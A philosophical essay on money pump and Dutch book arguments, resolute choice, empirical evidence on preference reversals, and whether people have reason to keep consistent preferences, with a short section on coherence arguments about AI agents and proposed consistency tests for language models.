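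If the academic's preferences are irrational *because* they cost her money, the case against them depends on how likely she is to meet such a dean and how much she minds losing $20. Derek Parfit has objected that cyclic preferences may also have good effects. If a rich eccentric paid people to have them, a critic who cared only about effects would have to recommend them.

The other view is that the loss only reveals a conflict that was already there. Its best-known examples concern degrees of belief. Suppose a man pays 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it stays dry. He has paid $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a *Dutch book*. Ramsey mentioned the risk of losing to a cunning bettor, but he also said that such a person's choices would depend on how the options were presented, which he considered absurd. Brian Skyrms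 developed this second point and treated the bettor as a dramatic device. David Lewis pointed out that one can always refuse to deal with bookmakers. He thought the man's mistake was holding two contradictory opinions about the value of the same transaction. David Christensen likewise argued that the bets expose a defect in the man's beliefs whether or not anyone places them.

Gustafsson is closer to this second view. He says he is criticizing the structure of the academic's preferences, not her decision to pay, which is sensible given those preferences. He doesn't claim that avoiding cycles is useful, so neither Parfit's objection nor the rarity of exploiters undermines his argument. He also needs no special assumption about money. Giving it away isn't irrational for someone who doesn't prefer to have more, and a pump could use anything else the person cares about.

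The consistency reading also needs the second view, on which the loss is only a sign that the preferences conflict. If the loss itself made the preferences irrational, the reason to be consistent would be to avoid losing things, which is an aim like any other. But on the second view, critics have to identify the conflict without appealing to the loss. The conflict is easy to identify in the case of the man with the tickets, at least if two tickets together are worth the sum of their separate values. He values the same dollar at $1.20 when it comes as two bets and at $1 when it comes as a dollar. The academic's case is similar, because her preferences lead her to A with $20 less, though by those same preferences she would rather have A without the loss.

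A conflict is much harder to find in the woman with the 100 tickets, who is inconsistent only if her later preferences have to agree with her earlier ones. Johanna Thoma argues that the pump relies on two different standards of success. The first, which makes backward induction plausible, is that a person should do as well as she can by her preferences among the options still open to her. The second, which is needed to count the woman's payment as a failure, is that she should do well by her preferences among the options that were open at the start. Gustafsson answers that both standards are plausible, that they never conflict for people who maximize expected utility, and that someone whose preferences force her to violate one of them is irrational. This answer is sound if rationality requires both. But someone who thinks that people need only do their best with the options they still have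 can accept the first standard without the second, and then the lost dollar is not evidence of a conflict.

Money pumps reveal inconsistency only if they don't also work on consistent people. Imagine someone who likes money and receives an endless series of offers. Each offer adds to her winnings, and she can stop whenever she likes, but if she never stops, she has to return everything and pay a fee. At every stage it seems better to accept one more offer. Gustafsson replies that rationality can't require her to accept them all, because she would then foresee the fee and refuse the first one. But wherever she stops, she could have had more by stopping later. He therefore counts paying for what one could have kept as a sign of irrationality, but not giving up a sure benefit.

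### Sticking to a plan

The academic could avoid the dean's pump by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and then doing so. Edward McClennen called this *resolute choice*. A resolute person carries out the plan she has adopted, even when she would have chosen differently without it. Similarly, the woman with the tickets could decide to keep her $2,400 whatever she learns.

Gustafsson considers six accounts of how a resolute person sticks to her plan, and he rejects them all. On one account, she follows the plan while still preferring to abandon it. That preference is supposed to reflect everything she cares about, so he thinks the plan no longer serves her ends. On another, adopting the plan changes her preferences, but then she avoids the loss only by giving up the preferences that the argument was meant to criticize. On a third, adopting the plan makes her unable to abandon it, but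 then she has an option that the original problem didn't include, just as sailing past the Sirens tied to the mast is a different option for Odysseus from sailing past them untied.

A resolute person might instead *care* about keeping to her plans, or about not being the victim of a money pump. She would then prefer to refuse the last offer, so nobody could exploit her. Gustafsson considers such a preference irrational because, when the academic chooses between A and C at the end, whatever reasons she had for her earlier decision no longer apply. Caring about a lost opportunity at that point is like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it.

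He acknowledges that this restricts what people may rationally prefer and so departs from a purely formal approach to decision theory. A defender of the consistency reading can't easily accept that restriction, because a woman who values keeping to her plans has consistent preferences and loses nothing. Her critics have to argue that her plans don't deserve this loyalty, which is a judgment about her reasons. The money pump argument still applies to people who don't care about their past plans, and that may be most people when the plan is to turn down a better contract.

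The mildest form of resolute choice is to follow a plan unless one prefers not to. This doesn't help the academic, who prefers C at the last offer. But it would save the woman with the army post. If she planned to keep it, she could do so at offer 4 without going against any preference. Gustafsson objects that it wouldn't be irrational for her to take the church post instead, since the better version of that post, which she turned down at offer 3, is no longer available.

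This may be true, but she could still know what she will do. Suppose she always stays where she is when she has no preference. Then she can correctly predict that refusing all four offers will cost her nothing. Gustafsson's rule of caution still requires her to pay the dollar, because it ignores how certain she is about her later choices. He grants that this may seem puzzling. It is also a good reason to doubt the rule, because she does better by her own preferences if she doesn't follow it. The pump against gaps is therefore much less convincing than the pump against cycles.

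### Do inconsistent people lose money?

Psychologists have often assumed that inconsistency is expensive. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, searched for evidence of this and found 107 articles on money pumps and transitivity, none of which showed that anyone with cyclic choices had become a money pump. The lack of actual cases wouldn't matter if money pumps were only meant to reveal a conflict between preferences.

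In a typical experiment on *preference reversals*, people choose between a lottery with a high chance of a small prize and one with a low chance of a large prize. Many choose the safer lottery but put a higher price on the riskier one. Suppose someone prices the safer lottery at $3 and the riskier one at $5. An experimenter can sell her the riskier lottery for $5, exchange it for the safer one, which she prefers, and then buy the safer one back for $3. She ends up with no lottery and $2 less than she started with.

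Of 1,036 articles on such reversals, only four tested whether people paid for them in this way. In one experiment, 33 per cent of choices were reversals at first, but the rate halved after three rounds and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth. In another, the number of reversals in one group fell from 55 to 1 after three transactions. In a third, the number of reversals was already low and did not fall, but their average cost fell by 39 per cent.

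In 2011 Arkes and colleagues asked the roughly 1,000 researchers on a mailing list for examples of inconsistency that had made people poorer, less healthy or less accurate in their beliefs. They received ten suggestions and judged only one worth a closer look, an experiment in which people placed hypothetical bets that broke a law of probability. They also cite an experiment with more than 800 participants in which people who violated expected utility theory and made inconsistent choices over time earned more on average than those who did not.

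Consistent beliefs don't guarantee good decisions either. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) studied what men believed about a screening test for prostate cancer and found no evidence that inconsistent beliefs led to economic loss. Arkes and colleagues report that consistency and accuracy were uncorrelated among the 125 academics in this study, and that the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs.

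Arkes and colleagues conclude that consistency is not a universal standard of rationality. They also warn that the lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm doesn't show it is harmless, because hardly anyone has looked. But the experiments on preference reversals show people losing money before they learn. In everyday life nobody arranges such lessons, so a person might never discover that her inconsistent prices were costing her money.

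Gustafsson is untroubled by these findings. He says it would be more worrying if otherwise rational people let others exploit them repeatedly without revising their preferences. If they revise them to escape, they have learned the argument's intended lesson. This is a fair reply for someone who thinks the loss is only a sign of conflicting preferences, but it doesn't help those who recommend consistency for its practical benefits, since the evidence suggests that consistency makes little measurable difference for most people most of the time.

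### Artificial agents

Some researchers have used these arguments to predict how advanced AI systems will behave. A capable agent would presumably not waste its resources, so if every agent that doesn't maximize expected utility is open to exploitation, capable agents should maximize it. The *Coherence Arguments* page on the online forum LessWrong lists the main posts on the subject, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, which supports the inference, and Rohin Shah's *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*.

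Writers on AI safety often claim that theorems prove an agent must either be representable as an expected utility maximizer or be liable to pursue a *dominated* strategy, meaning one that is worse than some other available strategy. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. The philosopher Adam Bales has also argued that an AI system can avoid exploitation without acting as if it maximized expected utility. One commenter on Thornley's piece objected that he needed a stronger case against Completeness and against other ways of constructing a Dutch book.

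Thornley is right about the representation theorems, which derive a utility function from the axioms without any claim about exploitation. The conclusion about AI also requires money-pump arguments and their premises, and these are weakest on completeness. Gustafsson objected that an agent would have no reason to keep to a plan when it lacks a preference, but a prediction about machines doesn't depend on their having a reason. Engineers could build a system that has gaps in its preferences and abandons a plan only when it prefers to, and it would lose nothing from the four offers.

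A more modest use of consistency is to test existing systems. The economist Isaiah Andrews proposes this for language models: Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, points out that an examiner can check whether a model obeys the axioms from its own answers, without knowing the right answers or asking people to rate them. He suggests three tests:

- *Beliefs.* The examiner asks for the probabilities of logically related events and calculates the largest profit that a bettor could guarantee against the answers. For a model that gives both rain and dry weather a probability of 0.6, this is 10 cents for every dollar staked.
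- *Preferences.* The model divides a budget among several goods at different prices. A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat states exactly which sets of choices fit some utility function.
- *Both together.* The model divides money among assets that pay out in different circumstances. The examiner checks whether a single set of probabilities and a single utility function, with diminishing returns to money, could explain all its choices.

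Each test gives a score that engineers could also use in training. The theorems work in both directions, so if a model passes a test, some probabilities or utilities fit its answers, and no further analysis of those answers could show that it broke the axioms. The examiner should give the model a fixed role in each set of questions, because its answers as a cautious retirement planner need not agree with its answers in another role.

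Earlier tests have had mixed results. In 2023, GPT-3.5 scored above 0.997 on average, out of a perfect 1, on budget problems with two goods, better than people do in comparable experiments. A 2026 study found that language models often violated von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, though less often when they reasoned more before answering. Another study found that larger models largely obeyed the axioms of expected utility, but later work still found a good deal of inconsistency.

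Andrews acknowledges limits to his proposal. The choice of axioms matters, because expected utility theory rules out some attitudes that may be reasonable, such as preferring known risks to unknown ones. The combined test covers only payments of money. And a model with terrible beliefs and aims could pass every test, so he offers the scores as a supplement to other ways of evaluating and training models. The study that found that larger models mostly obey the axioms also found that their choices revealed some unappealing goals.

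## Is there a reason to have consistent preferences?

If the loss in a money pump is only a sign that someone's preferences conflict, the pump does not explain why she should mind the conflict. Suppose Transitivity is a rule of consistency, and the academic breaks it by preferring contract A to B, B to C and C to A. Does she have any reason to change her preferences?

Jonathan Way's *Two Accounts of the Normativity of Rationality* contrasts morality and prudence, which are normative, with etiquette and freemasonry, which are not. The academic's mistake might be like a freemason's wrong handshake, or more like imprudence.

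According to Sugden, some economists equate rationality with consistency and call choices consistent if some theory can predict them, so for them the question hardly arises. On this view, someone who picks shares by the phases of the moon is perfectly rational according to a theory that mentions the moon. Jevons did not need to tell people to be consistent either, because he assumed that every desire is at bottom a desire for a single quantity, utility, which implies that preferences are transitive. Economists who gave up that psychology but kept Transitivity as a rule that people *ought* to follow need to give a reason for following it. Sugden raised this question in *Why Be Consistent?*, a 1985 paper critical of choice theory, and in his later survey he argues that the axioms are far stronger than Hume's account of rationality can justify.

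### Which preference has to change?

Philosophers state requirements of coherence in two ways. For Transitivity they are:

- *Narrow scope*: if she prefers A to B and B to C, then rationality requires her to prefer A to C.
- *Wide scope*: rationality requires that, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C.

Under the narrow-scope rule, if she prefers A to B and B to C, she must prefer A to C. The wide-scope rule only prohibits having the first two preferences without the third, so she can also comply by giving up one of the first two.

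The narrow-scope rule has a strange result when someone's preferences form a cycle. Suppose the academic prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Because she prefers A to B and B to C, the rule requires her to prefer A to C. By the same reasoning, she must prefer B to A and C to B, so she has to reverse all three preferences. If she did, her new preferences would also form a cycle, and she would have to reverse them all again.

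Defenders of narrow scope usually have other cases in mind, such as someone who believes she ought to exercise but doesn't intend to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think it more rational to form the intention because of the belief than to drop the belief because the intention is missing. This is plausible, since we normally base our intentions on our beliefs about what we ought to do. But the academic's three preferences are all of the same kind, and none is the natural basis for the others, so wide scope suits Transitivity better.

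The wide-scope rule does not determine which preference the academic should give up to get rid of the cycle. Staras (2019) treats the axioms of choice theory as requirements of rationality and looks at where reasoning fails to give people rational preferences. Reasoning typically adds an attitude to existing ones. The academic could reason from her first two preferences to a preference for A over C, but if she still prefers C to A as well, she is worse off than before and still has to give up a preference.

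### Can bad preferences create reasons?

Suppose a man with a grudge prefers burning down his neighbour's house to burning down the garden shed, and prefers burning down the shed to leaving the property alone. He also prefers leaving the property alone to burning down the house, so his preferences form a cycle. Only the last preference is decent, but under the narrow-scope rule the first two require him to prefer burning down the house to leaving the property alone. If people have a reason to do whatever rationality requires, then just having two terrible preferences gives him a reason to have a third, which philosophers call *bootstrapping*.

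Darwall separated coherence from reasons to block inferences of this kind. When he wrote *Impartial Reason*, many philosophers believed that all of a person's reasons depend on her desires or ends. Some defended this view by claiming that it is irrational not to intend the means to one's ends. They inferred that people who don't intend the means fail to respond to their reasons, and concluded that ends create reasons. Darwall accepted the claim but rejected the inference, so he could call Jo incoherent without saying that she had a reason to pick up the cleaver.

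Darwall treated the rule to maximize subjective utility in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows he can do it by pressing a button. Pressing it maximizes his expected utility, so if he prefers not to press it, his preferences don't fit his beliefs and his other desires. On Darwall's view, this mismatch doesn't give the madman even a weak reason to press it.

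That is a good result, but it applies to everyone else too. If maximizing his expected utility gives the madman no reason to press the button, then maximizing hers gives the traveller no reason to go to Bangkok. She may still have excellent reasons to go, but they have to come from facts about Bangkok.

A defender of the axioms might still hope that people have a reason to be coherent, as long as the requirement has wide scope. The man with the grudge would then have a reason to change *one* of his three preferences. It doesn't follow that he has a reason to change the decent one, even if he is unwilling to change the others. To derive that, we would need *factual detachment*, the principle that if rationality requires "if p, then q", and p is true, then rationality requires q. Most philosophers who have considered this principle reject it.

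Joseph Raz argues that the man still has a reason to give up his decent preference. We seem to have some reason to do anything that helps us do what we have reason to do, and giving up that preference would help him become consistent. One can answer that Raz's principle is too broad. A hungry person has a reason to relieve his hunger, and killing himself would relieve it, but it is hard to believe that his hunger gives him any reason to kill himself. Some philosophers accept that it does, and say that this sounds wrong only because nobody would bother to mention a reason that others so heavily outweigh.

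Kieran Setiya uses a weaker principle, that reasons for an end are also reasons for whatever is *necessary* to achieve it. If the man can't get rid of his two terrible preferences, he can become consistent only by giving up the decent one, so any reason to be consistent is a reason to give it up. The weaker principle also has awkward cases. If a college can improve its policies only by killing an old don who vetoes every change, the reasons for improving them don't seem to be reasons for killing him.

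Michael Bratman, who thinks the reason for coherence comes from the value of governing oneself, answers Setiya differently. He suggests that people don't have this reason when they can't change the attitudes in question. This gives the right result for the man with the grudge, but it is a large concession, because it means he has no reason to do anything about his preferences even though they are still inconsistent.

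### Does consistency serve some further aim?

In *Why Be Rational?* (2005), Niko Kolodny argued that there is no general reason to comply with requirements of coherence. He raised the danger of bootstrapping, and he also asked what such a reason could be. Someone can have coherent attitudes that no reasons support, so it makes sense to ask why she should want coherence, even though it makes no sense to ask what reason we have to respond to our reasons.

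Kolodny also doubts that coherence could guide people's thinking in the way a reason should. We usually form attitudes by considering what they are about. The academic compares the ranks and salaries in the contracts, and it would be odd for her to prefer one job to another *because* that would make her preferences coherent.

Savage seems to be a counterexample, since he reversed a preference to make it fit the Sure Thing Principle. So does the traveller, who used her answer about Bangkok to choose between two unfamiliar tickets. Kolodny could reply that she took her answer as evidence of how good Bangkok would be, so she was still thinking about the tickets and not about coherence. Realists about utility can accept this explanation. Constructivists can't easily accept it, because they think her answer defines her utility for Bangkok and is not evidence of anything further. They therefore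 have a greater need than realists to explain why coherence itself should matter to her.

Several philosophers answer that coherence is valuable because it is necessary for something else, or at least helps to achieve it. Christine Korsgaard proposes that this is being an agent at all, Bratman that it is self-government, Wedgwood that it is choosing what is objectively choiceworthy, and Carl Mildenberger that it is being interpretable by others. Critics ask of each proposed goal whether people need coherence to achieve it, and whether everyone has a reason to want it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has yet shown that the answer to both questions is yes for any of these proposals.

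The academic's case shows how hard it is to derive the axioms from the requirements of agency. Her preferences among three contracts are cyclic, but she still teaches her classes, makes plans and carries them out, so she is still an agent who runs her own life. If nearly all her preferences were cyclic, she might be unable to complete any project. Agency and self-government may therefore give people a reason to be mostly consistent, but a person has a utility function only if her preferences never violate the axioms.

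The man with the grudge is a problem for Wedgwood's proposal. If "more choiceworthy" is transitive, anyone with cyclic preferences must be wrong about at least one pair of options. But the man is already wrong about two pairs, and if he becomes consistent by reversing his decent preference, he will be wrong about all three. Consistency is necessary for getting everything right, but it doesn't necessarily bring someone who will still get something wrong closer to the truth.

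Inconsistency doesn't have to frustrate a person's own aims either. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory*, Loomes and Sugden extend a theory of choices made to avoid regret, like Cathy's, to sets of more than two options. Under their generalization, someone whose choices between pairs form a cycle will not go around the cycle forever, and nobody can money-pump her into bankruptcy. In *Inconsistency is not pathological*, the economist Mario Rizzo gives three examples in which people follow a rule that suits their environment and end up with intransitive preferences, without harming their own goals or society's.

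### Consistency for its own sake

Nicholas Southwood thinks it is a mistake to look for a further aim. He follows the philosopher H. A. Prichard, who argued in 1912 that nobody can justify morality by pointing to something outside it. If someone asks why she should keep a promise, telling her that she will be happier if she does misses the point. Her promise is reason enough. Southwood likewise thinks that if coherence forbids a combination of attitudes, that is itself a reason to avoid it.

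This avoids the problem of linking coherence to agency or success. But Kolodny thinks it is fetishistic to aim at coherence for its own sake, and John Brunero points out that a reason to be coherent is not self-evident in the way Prichard thought moral duties were. *Explaining the Virtue of Consistency* (2021) also asks whether there are distinctive reasons to be consistent that don't reduce to other goods. It discusses Kant, who made consistency a central test of whether an action is moral. Many people think his view offers, in Onora O'Neill's phrase, "a dismal choice between triviality and implausible rigorism".

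Theorists of preference face much the same choice. It may be self-evident that nobody should prefer tea to coffee and also coffee to tea, but that principle alone doesn't justify most of expected utility theory. The axioms that the theorems depend on are less obvious. Cathy can state her reason for choosing in a cycle, and many people who read Savage's argument against their answers to Allais's problem kept those answers. Southwood's view doesn't help to decide whether such people are incoherent. At most, it implies that if they are, their incoherence counts against them.

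### Could anyone really have inconsistent preferences?

Donald Davidson, who helped invent the example of the dean and his contracts, later defended a more radical answer, that consistency is part of what it is to have preferences. On this view, asking why we should have consistent preferences is a bit like asking why triangles should have three sides. Davidson compared attributing attitudes to people with measuring length. We could not assign lengths to rods if one rod could be longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first. Similarly, we could not attribute preferences to a creature whose behaviour had no coherent pattern.

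People are supposed to be able to have inconsistent preferences, though nobody can draw a triangle with four sides. If they can't, Transitivity is not a requirement. Korsgaard has argued that a genuine requirement of rationality must be possible to violate. Some sceptics conclude that coherence requires nothing of anyone because, they say, what looks like incoherence is always something else.

Davidson's view is more plausible if it requires only that most of a person's preferences fit together. The academic can then have cyclic preferences among the contracts, because we can identify them against a background of other preferences that make sense. But this weaker requirement gives her no reason to remove the cycle, since she already meets it.

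Alex Worsnip takes an intermediate view, on which people count as having certain attitudes only if they are disposed to revise them when they become fully aware that the attitudes clash. So a person can be incoherent, but only if she is disposed to change her attitudes once she notices. Savage reported having this disposition toward his own cycles. Cathy doesn't have it, because she understands her cycle and is content with it. On Worsnip's view, either she lacks the preferences she is betting her money on, or they were never incoherent. The second is easier to believe, so his proposal can't be used to criticize her.

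David Velleman connects consistency with a desire to make sense to oneself. Someone whose preferences obey the axioms can understand her choices as the pursuit of things she values, to the degree that she values them. Most people want to understand what they are doing, so this would give them a reason to obey the axioms. But people can make sense of themselves without the axioms. Cathy's regret explains her choices very well, just as good manners explain why the guest never takes the largest piece of cake.

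Sugden (2005), in *Why rationality is not a consequence of Hume's theory of choice*, proposes a test that is fair to such people. A person's behaviour is non-rational if it systematically violates the axioms *and* she couldn't credibly offer the causes of that behaviour as her reasons for it. Someone who always takes whichever bet comes first on the page, and so chooses inconsistently, fails the test, because "it came first" is no reason to take a bet. Cathy passes the test. This seems a better standard than the axioms alone, but under it a violation is only grounds for suspicion, and the verdict depends on whether the person's explanation is a credible reason.

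### When every preference is permitted

Benjamin Kiesewetter and Errol Lord try to answer Kolodny without finding any special reason to be coherent. Kiesewetter holds that attitudes are incoherent if there is no situation in which a person's reasons could support all of them. For example, evidence never adequately supports both a statement and its denial, so anyone who believes both holds at least one belief without sufficient reason. On this view, incoherence always involves a failure to respond to reasons, and nobody needs a further reason to avoid that. According to a review in *Mind* of his *The Normativity of Rationality*, Kiesewetter also objects that it is obscure what a rational requirement could be if we need have no reason to comply with it.

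The account works well for the academic if some contracts really are better than others. If her reasons support a preference only for the better of two contracts, and "better" is transitive, then her reasons can't support all three preferences.

It works less well when options are hard to compare. Take the choice between the army and the church again. Let A be the army post, A+ the same post with $500 more, and B the church post. A+ is slightly better than A, but B is neither better nor worse than either of them, and not exactly as good. Suppose a woman has these preferences:

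| She prefers | What her reasons appear to say about it |
|---|---|
| A+ to A | They require it, because A+ is the same job with more money |
| A to B | They permit it, because neither is better |
| B to A+ | They permit it, because neither is better |

These preferences form the cycle A+ ≻ A ≻ B ≻ A+, yet no single preference goes against her reasons. If the cycle is irrational, a person can be incoherent without failing to respond to any reason.

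The same thing can happen with beliefs. In an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's evidence permits her to give a statement a probability of either 0.6 or 0.61, and so to give its denial either 0.4 or 0.39. If she gives the statement 0.61 and its denial 0.4, her evidence permits each probability, but they add up to 1.01.

Kiesewetter and Lord could deny that the woman may prefer A to B. If neither post is better, perhaps her reasons permit only a gap, just as some philosophers think that evidence of this kind supports a range of probabilities rather than an exact one. Her cycle then contains two preferences that her reasons don't support, which is consistent with their account. But this reply is a problem for a defender of expected utility theory. Any utility function that covers the three posts assigns a higher number to A+ than to A, so the number for B must differ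 from at least one of the two. Everyone with such a function therefore has at least one preference that her reasons forbid. To respond to her reasons, she would have to violate Completeness, and it would be a mistake to fill the gaps in her preferences, even coherently.

Lord also replies, as Kolodny has suggested, that when a person adopts an intention her reasons merely permit, the intention may change her reasons. Someone who was free to shop or stay at home may have to get on her bike once she has decided to shop. Similarly, the woman's preference for A over B might give her a reason to prefer A+ to B, in which case her preference for B over A+ goes against her reasons. This limited bootstrapping applies only to permitted attitudes, so it doesn't help the man with the grudge. However, while it is easy to see why deciding to join the army should affect what the woman has reason to do next,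 it is much harder to see why merely preferring the army to the church should.

Kiesewetter similarly argues that people who intend an end but not the means are likely to waste effort on something they will never achieve. But a ranking of careers wastes nothing by itself. The woman would lose something only if she exchanged A+ for B and then B for A, and she might never get the chance.

Recent work on structural rationality explores a different explanation, that attitudes are incoherent when they cannot all succeed (Julian Fink; Samuel Fullhart and Camilo Martinez, *Coherence as Joint Satisfiability*). A preference might succeed by being correct or by being satisfied. If a preference is correct only when the preferred option is better, the woman's three preferences can't all be correct, because A+ would have to be better than itself. That would explain why her cycle is incoherent even though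 no single preference in it is forbidden.

It is less clear that this gives her a reason to change. Suppose she reverses her last preference and ranks the posts A+, A, B. Her three preferences could now all be correct if the army were better than the church, but it isn't, so two of them are incorrect, as many as before. And if success means getting the preferred option, her original preferences can all succeed, as long as she faces the choices on separate occasions. She can take A+ over A, A over B, and B over A+.

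### If there is no such reason

Kolodny concludes that people have no reason to be coherent as such, and he tries to explain why they seem to have one. On his *transparency account*, rationality requires people to have the attitudes that they believe they have conclusive reason to have. If the academic believes she has conclusive reason to prefer A to C, then it seems to her that she has such a reason, whether or not she does. Way defends a related account, on which a rational person does what she would have conclusive reason to do if her beliefs were true.

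In *Rationality, Normativity, and Transparency* (2009), Jason Bridges argues that Kolodny's explanation fails. One difficulty is that we criticize other people as irrational even when we don't share their beliefs about their reasons, so how things seem to them can't explain why the criticism seems to matter to us. A more basic difficulty for preferences is that a person can have cyclic preferences without any belief about what she has reason to prefer, and neither account then explains what is wrong with them.

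Veit (2024), in *What to make of intransitive preferences?*, thinks we should stop asking whether Transitivity is true, because the dispute rests on the mistaken idea that there is one true theory of rationality. He recommends using several concepts of rationality and including Transitivity or leaving it out depending on a model's purpose. That is sensible advice for an economist predicting how people will behave, but it doesn't help the woman with three job offers, who isn't building a model and wants to know whether anything counts against keeping all her preferences. There may be no reason against keeping them unless somebody is likely to exploit them.

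## If consistency binds us, is it still only consistency?

Suppose the academic has a reason to get rid of her cycle even if nobody ever exploits it. Anyone who thinks people ought to obey the axioms would welcome this, but it creates a new difficulty for the consistency reading. That reading was attractive because it requires only that preferences fit together. A reason that applies to her whatever she prefers seems to go beyond that requirement.

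### The objection

The objection has five steps:

1. If "maximize expected utility" only describes a pattern among preferences, a person whose preferences don't fit the pattern has not failed at anything.
2. Defenders of the consistency reading say that she *has* failed.
3. If she has failed, some standard binds her whatever she prefers.
4. A standard that binds her whatever she prefers does not come from her preferences.
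5. A standard that does not come from her preferences is a substantive demand.

If all five steps are right, anyone who says people ought to maximize expected utility is making a substantive demand, even if she defines utility by preferences.

Step 1 looks safe, since a fifteen-line poem is no worse for not being a sonnet. Economists who use expected utility theory only to predict behaviour can stop here and reject step 2. The philosopher Jean Hampton (1994) says in *The Failure of Expected-Utility Theory as a Theory of Reason* that von Neumann and Morgenstern presented it as a purely predictive theory. If people don't behave as such a theory predicts, the theory is mistaken. But many later writers, especially outside economics, have adopted expected utility theory as an account of reason, and they can't treat violations as harmless.

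Hampton finds two very different answers to the question of how the theory portrays reason. For the philosopher David Gauthier, it puts into practice the idea that reason is purely *instrumental*, meaning that its only role is to help people get what they want. For Savage, it is a formal, non-instrumental description of how we reason. As her title suggests, Hampton thinks the theory fails as an account of reason. Thalos (2017), in *Expectational v. Instrumental Reasoning*, suggests reading her as one of the critics who think the theory handles means and ends badly when risks are unusual, for instance when probabilities are very small.

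Gauthier's answer seems to offer a way around step 3. He belongs to a tradition going back to Thomas Hobbes that tries to justify moral and political rules by showing that they serve each person's interests. These interests need not be selfish. Morris and Ripstein explain in *Practical Rationality and Preference* that someone who wants to help others or set up fair institutions has reasons to pursue those ends too. On this view, the academic's only obligation is to do what best serves her own ends, so the standard appears to get its authority from what she wants.

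Hampton, in *The Authority of Reason*, argues that we can't understand even instrumental reasons without appealing to objective authority. Imagine a man with a toothache who wants the pain to stop, knows that only a dentist can stop it, has nothing against dentists, and stays at home. His desire explains why he would benefit from seeing a dentist, but not why he *should* take the means to what he desires. Even if he also desires to take the means to his ends, he could fail to act on that desire too, and we would still need a rule that makes this failure a mistake. So if he has made a mistake, the rule about means and ends applies to him whether or not he wants to follow it. Thomas Nagel and Christine Korsgaard have also argued that desires alone can't supply this rule.

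One could avoid the conclusion by denying that the man has made a mistake. Some philosophers read Hume as rejecting all norms of reason, including the one about means. Hampton (1992), in *Rational Choice and the Law*, finds a related view in J. L. Mackie and Gilbert Harman, on which objective norms don't exist but claims about what is rational reduce to facts that science can study. "It would be rational to see a dentist" then means roughly that a dentist would get the man what he wants. He can accept that and still stay at home. This position is coherent, but a decision theorist who adopts it can no longer say that people ought to obey the axioms in any stronger sense.

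Savage's answer leads to step 4 more directly. As Sugden observes, Savage compares a person's choices with one another, rather than working out from her desires what she should choose. He counts certain patterns of choice as irrational without referring to her state of mind. If she has a reason to avoid those patterns, it can't depend on whether avoiding them gets her what she wants. A defender of Savage should therefore accept that consistency binds people whatever they prefer, and question whether that makes it substantive.

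### Three meanings of "substantive"

Calling a rule of choice substantive can mean at least three things:

- *Independent authority*: the rule applies to a person whatever she prefers.
- *Prescribed ends*: the rule tells her what to want.
- *Prescribed weighing*: the rule tells her how to weigh outcomes against one another when she doesn't know which she will get.

Steps 3 and 4 establish only independent authority. On the consistency reading, the theory prescribes neither ends nor a particular way of weighing outcomes, so the objection works only if independent authority implies that the theory prescribes at least one of them.

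A norm can bind everyone without prescribing ends, as the norm against contradictory beliefs shows. Suppose a woman believes both that her train leaves at nine and that it doesn't. The norm applies to her even if she is happy with the contradiction and cares nothing for the truth. But it doesn't settle which belief she should hold. She can comply by giving up either one or both, and she has to check a timetable to find out which is true.

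Sugden contrasts Kant with Hume using Kant's distinction between a *hypothetical* imperative, which applies to people who have a certain want, and a *categorical* imperative, which applies to people whatever they want. "Don't hold contradictory beliefs" is categorical. So is "don't have cyclic preferences", if it is a requirement at all. But neither gives anyone a goal to pursue.

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms do little to restrict what a person can want. Given any two lotteries that assign different probabilities to at least one outcome, someone can prefer the first without breaking an axiom. To show this, let each outcome's utility be its probability in the first lottery minus its probability in the second. The first lottery's expected utility then exceeds the second's by the sum of the squares of these differences, which is positive because at least one difference is not zero.

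The two tickets that the travel agent offered illustrate this:

| | Amsterdam | Bangkok | Cardiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.4 chance of Cardiff | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Difference, used as utility | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

With these utilities, the even chance has an expected utility of 0.2 and the other ticket −0.22. The traveller had to prefer the 0.4 chance of Cardiff only because of her other preferences. Someone who likes Bangkok best and Cardiff least can consistently prefer the even chance.

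The assumption that only final probabilities matter is the one exception. If a person enjoys suspense and prefers two draws to one, this assumption rules out her preference, whatever else she prefers. A defender can reasonably answer that the suspense belongs in the description of the outcome. But the defender then needs some limit on redescription, and the most promising limits are judgments about which differences a person may care about, so here the theory comes close to prescribing what people should want.

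Hampton reports a different argument that the theory prescribes an end. The legal philosopher Jules Coleman holds that rationality is itself a substantive notion. In his view, saying that people ought to maximize utility, understood as the satisfaction of their preferences, attributes to them an end that comes from reason. This is right if satisfying preferences is a goal in its own right, because someone with that goal might do well to replace her difficult ambitions with easy ones. But for a constructivist, utility only summarizes the traveller's preferences, so the traveller doesn't have to want utility in addition to the things she prefers.

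So step 5 fails if "substantive" means that the theory gives people ends. But giving consistency independent authority is itself controversial, which is a problem for a reading that was meant to avoid controversial claims about value. Hampton asks why someone who accepts that norms of reason are real should dismiss moral norms as human inventions. Most moral sceptics object to the idea of an objective norm, and that objection applies to "be consistent" as much as to "be kind". A defender can reply that the authority of consistency is no more mysterious than that of logic, which even moral sceptics rely on when they argue. This is a good reply if the axioms are like logic, but the comparison is easier to accept for the axioms' ban on cyclic preferences than for some of their other restrictions.

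### The way outcomes are weighed

Independence is the axiom most likely to prescribe a way of weighing outcomes. The woman who followed Buchak's rule in Allais's problem has the same aim and the same beliefs about the tickets as someone who maximizes expected winnings. She differs only in how much weight she gives to doing badly, yet Independence rules out her choices and allows the other person's.

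Thalos describes the theory in much the same way, as leaving people's attitudes to outcomes free from criticism but requiring them to derive their attitudes to gambles from these by one particular rule, averaging. The norm against contradictory beliefs has no comparable rule for combining attitudes. It prohibits holding both beliefs, without specifying how much one should count against the other.

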